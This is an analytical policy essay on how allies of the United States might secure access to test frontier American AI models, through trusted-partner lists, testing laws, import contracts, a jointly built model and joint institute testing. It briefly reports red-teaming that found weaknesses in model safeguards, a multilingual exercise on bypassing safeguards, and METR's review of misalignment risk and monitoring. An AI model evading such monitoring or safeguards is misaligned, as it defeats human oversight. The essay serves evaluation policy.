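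RUSI warns that restricting access could push other countries towards open-weight models, many of them Chinese. It notes that Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded model family on the Hugging Face platform, that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, and that Huawei markets DeepSeek's models in Africa and Latin America. These examples are good evidence that Chinese models are popular, but they do little to show that unpredictable American access is the reason. The models are free to download and easy to adapt to local languages, which would attract users even if Washington never cut anyone off.

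Close allies seem more likely to turn to technology of their own. The International Criminal Court chose a German office suite, and British companies are planning a domestic frontier model. In the CNAS index, the share of "sovereign" AI projects with no disclosed foreign partner also rose between April and August 2026. The June order fell within that period, but governments plan such projects over years, so most of the increase probably has other causes. Distrust also has causes besides lost access. *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust* (Scott, 2026) traces European officials' loss of trust to the White House's attempt to annex Greenland in early 2026, rather than to any particular dispute over technology.

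The claim that unpredictable access drives allies to China thus rests mostly on inference. The evidence is stronger that unpredictable access gives them a reason to depend less on the United States. Egan accepts a version of this, warning that relying too much on restrictions could alienate allies and encourage them to find other suppliers.

Leverage over China is also a poor reason to keep allies from testing models. Letting a British laboratory query Mythos for four days does not send chips to China, and Egan proposes including Britain and Australia as "trusted frontier AI partners". The argument supports export controls on chips much better than it supports American control of evaluation.

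### One evaluator or several

Few people can test a frontier model well, and a developer has limited staff to help them. If one government does the work for everyone, it can gather the best testers, use the same methods on every model and draw on secret intelligence about how attackers operate. The executive order of June 2026 moves toward this by letting US agencies examine new models first.

Duplication would be a problem if every ally wanted to run its own test. UK AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra took four days. Only seven tests of that length would fit one after another into the order's 30-day period, so the EU's 27 members could not each have one. Developers can let several teams test at once, but each team still needs accounts, explanations and answers to its questions.

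Separate teams do seem to find different things, though. Amazon's researchers and UK AISI's both found weaknesses in the Fable 5 safeguards that CAISI, according to Anthropic, considered extraordinarily strong. A government relying on CAISI's opinion alone would therefore have had an incomplete picture. The three teams may have tried different attacks for different lengths of time, so their different findings don't prove that any of them was careless.

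A second team can also help estimate how many faults remain. Suppose one team finds 20 faults and another finds 15, including 5 that the first team found. If the teams worked independently and every fault was equally easy to find, the second team probably found about a quarter of all the faults, because it found a quarter of the first team's. That puts the total at about 60. Together the teams found 30, so about 30 remain. A single team can't make this estimate. Teams with similar training and software tend to find the same obvious faults, which makes the estimate too low, so a second evaluator is most useful when it works differently from the first.

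The US government's commercial interests are a further reason to want another examiner. The Commerce Department houses CAISI, promotes American AI exports and decides which exports to restrict. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that when Anthropic and OpenAI published their statement on encryption, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, called cooperation between the companies and the government "essential to America's commercial leadership and our national security". According to RUSI, President Trump has favoured government stakes in AI companies, after the government agreed to take 10% of the chipmaker Intel. An official whose government has these interests might hesitate to publish a finding that would hurt sales of an American model.

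This is evidence of a conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that any test was distorted. The government's actions in 2026 give little sign that it was too lenient with the industry. The Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's best models off the market in June, and Constantin reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. Axios described the NSA's oversight of such models as working like "a secret regulatory regime". The secrecy may matter more to allies than any bias, because they can't tell whether officials blocked a model for safety, commercial or political reasons.

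Allied examiners have interests too. The European Commission wants European AI companies to succeed, and Britain wants American companies to invest there. UK AISI needs developers' goodwill to get access to their next models. Several examiners with different interests are more reliable than one, mainly because each can notice what another has a reason to overlook.

### METR and two kinds of independence

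Under American control, people outside the companies can still check their claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) set out eight claims about misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. One was that there was "very unlikely" to be any unknown misalignment that was both severe and pervasive. Anthropic concluded that the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July.

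METR published its assessment on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their conclusion will therefore become less reassuring as the models improve.

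The review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR did not test the models for it. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. METR made small changes in response to Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An allied government that had read only the public version would probably have formed too favourable a view of that monitoring.

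METR had far more access, including extensive unpublished data, when it studied in November how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this kind of risk. Allied governments could read that conclusion but little of the basis for it. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, which the company said it did to avoid helping other AI developers.

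METR can disagree with Anthropic in public, which makes it a useful check on the developer. But it is an American organisation under American law, and no allied government can tell it what to examine. The table compares it with the public bodies that examine American models.

| Examiner | What the developer can limit | What the US government can limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR | Access, and which confidential evidence METR publishes | Access, through orders to METR or the developer |
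| CAISI | Access, where cooperation is voluntary | Its work and publications, since it is part of the government |
| UK AISI | Access | Access, through requests or orders to the developer |
| EU AI Office | Access, at the risk of a fine | Access, through export orders to the developer |

Under the June order, METR's American staff could have kept using Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, while UK AISI would have lost access either way. But UK AISI can warn British ministers about a danger that the US government would rather keep quiet, provided it has had access to the model.

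METR's reviews are good evidence that an outsider can find weaknesses in a developer's own assessment. They don't show that a foreign government would have found weaknesses METR missed, since no allied body has published a comparable review of the same evidence. A foreign government might also find it harder to get the same level of access as METR, which can't fine developers. RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to open their models to the EU's AI Office because it is a regulator.

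### Protection that allies could not afford alone

The encryption discovery also illustrates the most generous argument for American control. No ally had the chips and experienced researchers to build the unreleased models that found the weaknesses. American companies have already paid to develop these models, and their work also protects allies because repairs to widely used programs reach users everywhere. Egan's plan would extend the benefits by giving allies access to useful AI applications, so that they feel less need to build frontier systems themselves.

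An ally that tried to match American spending would probably get a weaker model and have less money for its hospitals and power stations. RUSI also cautions that attention to frontier models can distract from basic security, such as proper login checks, resistance to phishing and careful inspection of purchased software. Many of these measures need no frontier model, so allies can take them whatever the US government decides.

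Testing a model costs far less than building one, as UK AISI's cyber tests showed. Britain can evidently afford an expert laboratory, and other wealthy allies could fund one alone or jointly. The evidence on cost is good, but funding a laboratory doesn't give an ally access to closed models.

American protection is also less certain than it looks, because allies don't decide when they receive it, as the June order showed. Allies may still be better off accepting it than trying to replace it. But they can accept it and still do their own testing, and an ally with its own testers is better placed to notice gaps in the protection.

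## Proposals for guaranteed access and shared testing

Wealthy allies can afford their own testers, but those testers still need permission to examine a closed American model. Politicians and researchers have proposed several ways to make that permission more dependable. An ally could join a list of trusted partners in Washington, ban the sale of models it has not tested, or write access into its import contracts. Groups of allies could also test models together, or spend several hundred billion dollars to build a jointly owned model.

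### The trusted-partner scheme at Évian

The G7 summit in Évian opened three days after the June order cut foreigners off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), delegates raised a "trusted partners" scheme with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on the sidelines of the opening dinner. It would exempt a limited number of partners from the ban, and one diplomat said these could be countries or companies. The choice matters for testing because a scheme for countries could admit a public laboratory such as UK AISI, while a scheme for companies might admit only banks and power companies that want to repair their own systems.

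The G7 leaders' published statement on the economy, *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), does not create such a scheme. It asks finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the risks and opportunities of frontier models. It also asks the G7's cyber experts to share more information "as appropriate" and encourages cybersecurity agencies to talk to each other. It doesn't mention trusted partners or access to models.

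*The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) says that the leaders also unanimously agreed to "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. That would be the summit's most useful promise for testers, but the quoted words are not in the statement on growth. The promise may come from a text on protecting children online, since Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* lists several AI commitments from Évian that concern child safety.

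President Macron expected progress on access within weeks. But in July the US government began deciding which organisations could join Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this. By September companies were competing for "trusted partner" status without knowing how to qualify, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*.

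A place on such a list would help an allied laboratory evaluate models, perhaps before release. It would not entitle the laboratory to a developer's internal records or let its government stop a launch. Membership would cost little money, but Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* predicts that partners would have to accept American conditions on use and oversight. Those conditions could include limits on what a laboratory publishes. Washington could also remove a partner at any time, much as it asked developers in September to keep new models from British testers.

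Al Majalla's main objection is that the scheme would rank allies by how far Washington trusts them. Nobody has published the scheme's text, but the same article gives the American reasoning that opening the models to everyone could help hostile users, while a total ban would push allies towards other suppliers. This is a fair argument for having a list, but not for keeping the criteria secret. The Diffusion Rule at least published its tiers, so Poland could see which one it was in.

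### Testing as a condition of sale

A government that doesn't want to depend on an American list can bar companies from selling a model in its market until an official laboratory has tested it. The EU's AI Act already lets the AI Office demand access to models on the European market. Britain has no similar power, but MPs have been considering one.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in how Britain governs AI. Several concern evaluation, including the lack of statutory powers to obtain access to models and of required safety evidence before release. Others concern auditing, including the lack of independent checks of companies' safety claims, compulsory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. The committee also found that Britain lacks a "power to stop" and controls on how companies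 use models internally, which would help it constrain AI. Filling all these gaps would give Britain much broader powers than a rule about sales, which would not affect a model that a company used only for its own research.

In mid-October, the British government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) says the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. But on 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, according to *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (Business Quarter, 2026).

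These positions may be compatible, because a discretionary power would let ministers examine a model that worried them, whereas the law Reynolds rejected would require routine tests. But it is unclear how much the government wants to use the clause. When the Prime Minister's Office described the bill on 30 November, it mentioned stricter rules for essential services and data centres and the reporting of serious attacks within 24 hours, but no power to test AI models.

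Reynolds objects that Britain could lose access to technology developed abroad if it acts alone. The committee's summary offers a partial answer, that Britain won't benefit from AI unless people trust it and that recent incidents have damaged that trust. This is a good reason for testing, but it doesn't show that developers would keep supplying Britain.

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer earns £2 billion a year in Britain and a compulsory test delays each new model there by two weeks. Each delay would cost it about £77 million if it earned nothing in Britain during those weeks, but the real loss would be much smaller because customers could keep using the previous model. Leaving Britain would cost it the full £2 billion every year. The developer would therefore do better to wait, unless the law also demanded something it valued more than its British sales, such as a copy of the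 weights. British customers would still get each model two weeks late, which is a milder version of what Reynolds fears.

The threat of lost sales would not have worked for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic did not sell in Britain.

At the Labour Party conference, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had already given other reasons for not wanting a bill. He said that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, who thought Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". Training on unlicensed material exposes a developer to lawsuits from the owners but is unlikely to be a crime. Narayan's reasons also don't apply to models built in California and sold in Britain.

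Washington could forbid an American company to comply with a British testing law. Ministers would then have to waive the test or keep the model off the British market. Like the AI Act, a British law would be more useful against private requests from the White House than against a formal export order.

### Import agreements

An ally could instead try to secure access by contract. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026) makes the case for this from the American side. It recommends that the US government concentrate its AI exports programme on treaty allies and on undecided countries in the Global South. The government would bring American companies together to offer chips, data centres and models as a package. It would also help finance the projects and address foreign governments' worries about sovereignty.

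Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, one of the report's four co-authors, describes the buyer's side in *Import Imperatives*. He recommends agreements between governments and the main developers that would supply AI directly to the government and set guarantees for private companies' contracts. Leicht thinks ordinary API contracts are too weak for something a whole economy depends on, because young companies often change their prices and the models they offer. He divides the buyer's risks into three levels.

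| Risk | Leicht's comparison | His remedy | Likely effect on a testing laboratory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Higher prices or weaker versions | A predatory software company | Contracts and data centres that don't tie the country to one supplier | Small, because model usage is a minor part of the cost of testing |
| Reduced supply | OPEC | Suppliers in several countries, and perhaps some computing at home | Long tests could continue when chips are scarce |
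| Complete cut-off | Russia | A secure domestic site for national security work, and a weaker allied model in reserve | Testing could continue if the site held the weights and the contract allowed it |

The remedies mostly aim to keep a service running, so a government that also wants to inspect the service would have to add that right. It could ask for tests before release, notice of any change to the model and copies of the developer's incident reports. Companies may be open to some of this. *What "Sovereign AI" Means for U.S. AI Exports*, from the newsletter consensusdrift, finds auditability among the assurances that American companies discuss when they write about sovereignty and AI exports. But they may mean ordinary security and compliance checks, which would reveal little about a model's dangerous abilities.

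A country without much money can offer developers the data centres they need. In the interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht suggests building them quickly and letting American companies use them, on the condition that any model on sale in the United States is also on sale in the host country. He would make the deal with the companies rather than with the US government.

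Such a clause might guarantee little, as the events of 2026 show. Between 12 and 30 June, Fable 5 was unavailable to Americans too, so equal treatment would not have given allies access. Anthropic then gave Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organisations, and could have argued that the clause did not apply because the model was not on the American market. To be useful to testers, a clause would have to cover restricted models and name the laboratory that receives them.

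Leicht concedes that a buyer can't rule out a complete cut-off. A contract with Anthropic doesn't bind the Commerce Department, and it would probably excuse the company from doing anything that American law forbids. He answers that full independence costs too much, because a country that ran its economy on its own models and computers in peacetime would be "broke by the time wartime comes around". He also argues that a cut-off would destroy the exporting country's credibility for a long time. The June order weakens this argument, because officials issued it even though it was likely to damage that credibility.

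CNAS (2026) suggests that the exports programme should offer American open-weight models, which countries can adapt and audit without using American servers. These models are much harder to withdraw than other imports, because the US government could stop the next release but not remove the copies that foreign laboratories already have. However, CNAS would keep the most advanced abilities in closed models, so testers would still need permission to examine those models.

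The programme may also give close allies low priority. Just Security argues that it should focus on large countries that might otherwise commit to Chinese technology, because American companies already operate in allied markets. The programme's 78 applications may be a weaker sign of interest than they seemed. Officials said the number exceeded expectations, but former Commerce officials told Politico that it was far lower than expected, according to GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026).

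### A jointly built frontier model

Allies that owned a frontier model would not need anyone's permission to examine it. Abecassis and colleagues argue that a partnership of "bridge powers", their term for capable countries other than the United States and China, could build one. These countries would share the cost of the first and most expensive stage of training. They would then concentrate on research that doesn't require matching American scale, and sell to industries that need unusually reliable AI. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a shorter account of the plan, says countries outside the United States and China have most of the world's top researchers.

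Public AI (2025) promotes a similar idea, which it calls an "Airbus for AI" after the European aircraft maker. Governments and companies from several countries would jointly run a frontier laboratory built on open infrastructure.

Leicht (2026), a sceptic, gives the most detailed cost estimate. *The Moonshot*, his essay written just after the June order, estimates that a serious attempt would cost about $500 billion over four years. He invites readers to treat the result either as a plan or as proof that the idea is hopeless. He is fairly confident of the order of magnitude, but warns that his figures for chips and data centres could be far off.

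| Item | Estimated cost over four years |
| --- | --- |
| About 3 million advanced Nvidia chips and their data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Energy subsidies, payments to host regions and other measures to keep public support | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies outside the United States and China | $25 billion |
| Taking over public supercomputers and renting chips until the new sites open | $25 billion |
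| Energy and electricity grids | $13 billion |
| American AI agents to help with programming at the start | $3 billion |

These items total $486 billion to $511 billion. By Harithas's conversion, 3 million of Nvidia's B200 chips would equal about 6.8 million H100s, or 40% of the AI compute that Stanford HAI counts worldwide. The project would need all this even with few customers at first, because researchers would use the chips to run experiments and their own AI agents.

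Leicht's budget averages $125 billion a year, and the leading companies are spending on a similar scale. Amazon told investors in February 2026 that it expected to invest about $200 billion that year, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, forecast $175 billion to $185 billion. Leicht considers such comparisons misleading, since these companies need chips to serve billions of people. He instead compares the project's chips with the computing capacity that one major American developer already plans to build. He also points out that renting chips is expensive, citing the $1.25 billion a month ($15 billion a year) that Anthropic pays xAI for a single cluster.

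Leicht thinks the European Union, Canada and Australia are the most likely founders. Spending $125 billion a year would take about 0.5 percent of their combined economic output, which is affordable in an emergency but a lot to spend on a project that might fail. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on American security guarantees.

The governments could evaluate the finished model at any depth, audit its whole history and switch it off. But they would also own it, with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake, so they would need examiners who did not answer to the project. Their control would not extend to American models, which companies might still prefer and attackers might still use, so the coalition would need to keep testing those models.

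Washington couldn't take back a finished model's weights, but it could stop the project earlier by blocking sales of Nvidia chips. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield" in which the coalition would respond to a cutoff by withholding things that American chip production needs, such as the Dutch machines that print the finest circuits. Nvidia would then have a strong reason to lobby for the project. He calls this a highly risky bet.

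Other researchers think the money would be better spent elsewhere. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in using frontier AI in their governments and economies. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) says that these countries can't match the United States or China in every part of the industry and shouldn't try to be self-sufficient. Abecassis and colleagues reply that a partnership can choose promising areas that don't require the leaders' scale. Leicht is unconvinced because he thinks a developer with more chips and researchers would probably find any cheaper method first.

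He is equally critical of a smaller project that would stay a few months behind the leaders. He argues that if Washington restricts the best models, a weaker one won't replace them, and if it doesn't, importing them is cheaper than building one. This argument concerns economic and military strength, and is less persuasive for safety research. A public laboratory could learn a lot from a slightly weaker model if it had all the training records, which even the best open-weight Chinese models don't come with.

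### Joint testing by the AI institutes

Allies can test models together for far less money. Ten members, including Britain, Japan, the European Union and the United States, launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

In 2025 Singapore's institute led an exercise to test whether a model's safeguards work equally well in different languages. Participants came from Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea. They translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass the safeguards. A language model judged the answers, and people also reviewed them.

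The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the automated judge both varied with the language and the type of harm. A laboratory relying on the judge alone could therefore mistake an unsafe model for a safe one. The participants concluded that testers need translations that fit the local culture, better-tested instructions for the judge and clearer guidance for human reviewers.

With roughly 120 prompts for each combination of language and harm, the exercise was too small to measure every difference precisely. If a model answered 90% of them acceptably, the margin of error at 95% confidence would be about five percentage points either way. A gap of a few points between Malay and French could therefore be due to chance, although using the same prompts in every language makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

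One objection is that testing two downloadable models reveals little about the dangers of the newest closed ones. The participants presented their work as a first step towards shared methods, which partly answers the objection. Allied institutes can bring languages and local knowledge that an American laboratory may lack. The exercise did not show whether a developer would give nine institutes simultaneous access to an unreleased model.

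Joint testing could make requests for access easier to grant, because several institutes could divide the work within one test period instead of each requesting a separate one. One could attack the safeguards while another tested the model in Korean, and they could share the results. This would mostly require staff time. The US government could still tell the developer to refuse, which would deny access to all the institutes at once.

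### The Paris Call and the Manchester Compact

Two political initiatives could give this testing more support. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Google, Meta and the US government did not sign. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share warnings about serious incidents, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

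The safety group's criticism is fair, because the words "where appropriate" seem to leave the decision to the company. The Call's advantage is that two of the companies that control access to the strongest models have signed it. An ally could cite the promise if one of them refused a test, but a company under pressure from the White House would probably decide that the test was not appropriate. The shared warnings may be more useful in practice, because they would help governments audit companies and a developer can send one without giving anyone access to a model.

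The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a wider agreement through the G20, which includes the United States and China. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office lists four aims for the compact. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to step in when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

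The first three aims cover constraining, auditing and evaluating fairly well, but they don't specify who appoints the experts or what the experts may see. UK AISI is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The Manchester summit is not until November 2027 (Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). At their 2026 pace, developers may release several more generations of models before the leaders agree on anything.

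American opposition is the main obstacle. President Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves, and AI companies recently signed a self-regulation agreement in Washington, according to Butcher. Burnham counters that elected governments should shape the future of AI. But his business secretary has rejected compulsory testing at home, which makes it harder to ask other countries for binding rules. A voluntary compact might still be useful if it made developers accept the same tests everywhere, but Washington could still block a particular test.

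### Where the proposals conflict

Building a joint model would use up much of what allies could offer in return for access. Leicht acknowledges that the coercion shield uses some of the coalition's greatest sources of leverage to protect the project instead of securing access to American models. The Netherlands, for example, can't easily threaten to withhold chip-making machines while asking for trusted-partner status. The project would also need American goodwill at the start, because its researchers would rely on American AI agents until they had built their own. Leicht notes that Anthropic already limits the use of its best models for developing rival ones.

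It could also reduce the amount of testing that allies can do now. Leicht would take public supercomputers away from their current users until the project's own data centres opened. These could include JUPITER in Germany, and Isambard-AI if Britain joined. Safety researchers might lose access to these machines for a year or more in return for a model that could still fail. One percent of the project's budget would be $5 billion, more than five times the £700 million Britain recently announced for AI testing and cyber defence together.

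Separate deals can also weaken collective bargaining. Leicht worries that Washington could offer Britain new data centres and a broad exemption from export controls to keep it out of a coalition. A trusted-partner list would make such offers easier, because each ally would have something of its own to lose. Britain might reasonably accept, since early access to the next Mythos would be worth more in the short term than a share in a model that hasn't been built. Countries with less to offer, such as Portugal or Greece, would then have fewer partners.

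Joint testing could also strain trusted-partner status. Burnham has offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries. American officials would have little reason to object to the institute sharing its methods, but if it shared detailed results from an unreleased American model, they might decide that giving Britain access meant giving it to everyone. The institutes would need to agree with the developer beforehand on which findings they could share.

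Testing laws and import agreements are easier to combine, although Reynolds treats a testing law as a threat to access. A government could promise a developer a single test with a fixed deadline, and in return the developer could promise to supply restricted models as well as those on general sale. A group of countries could offer more by accepting one another's results, so that the developer would not have to repeat the same test in each country. The US government would still have to allow the model to be exported or the testers to enter the United States.
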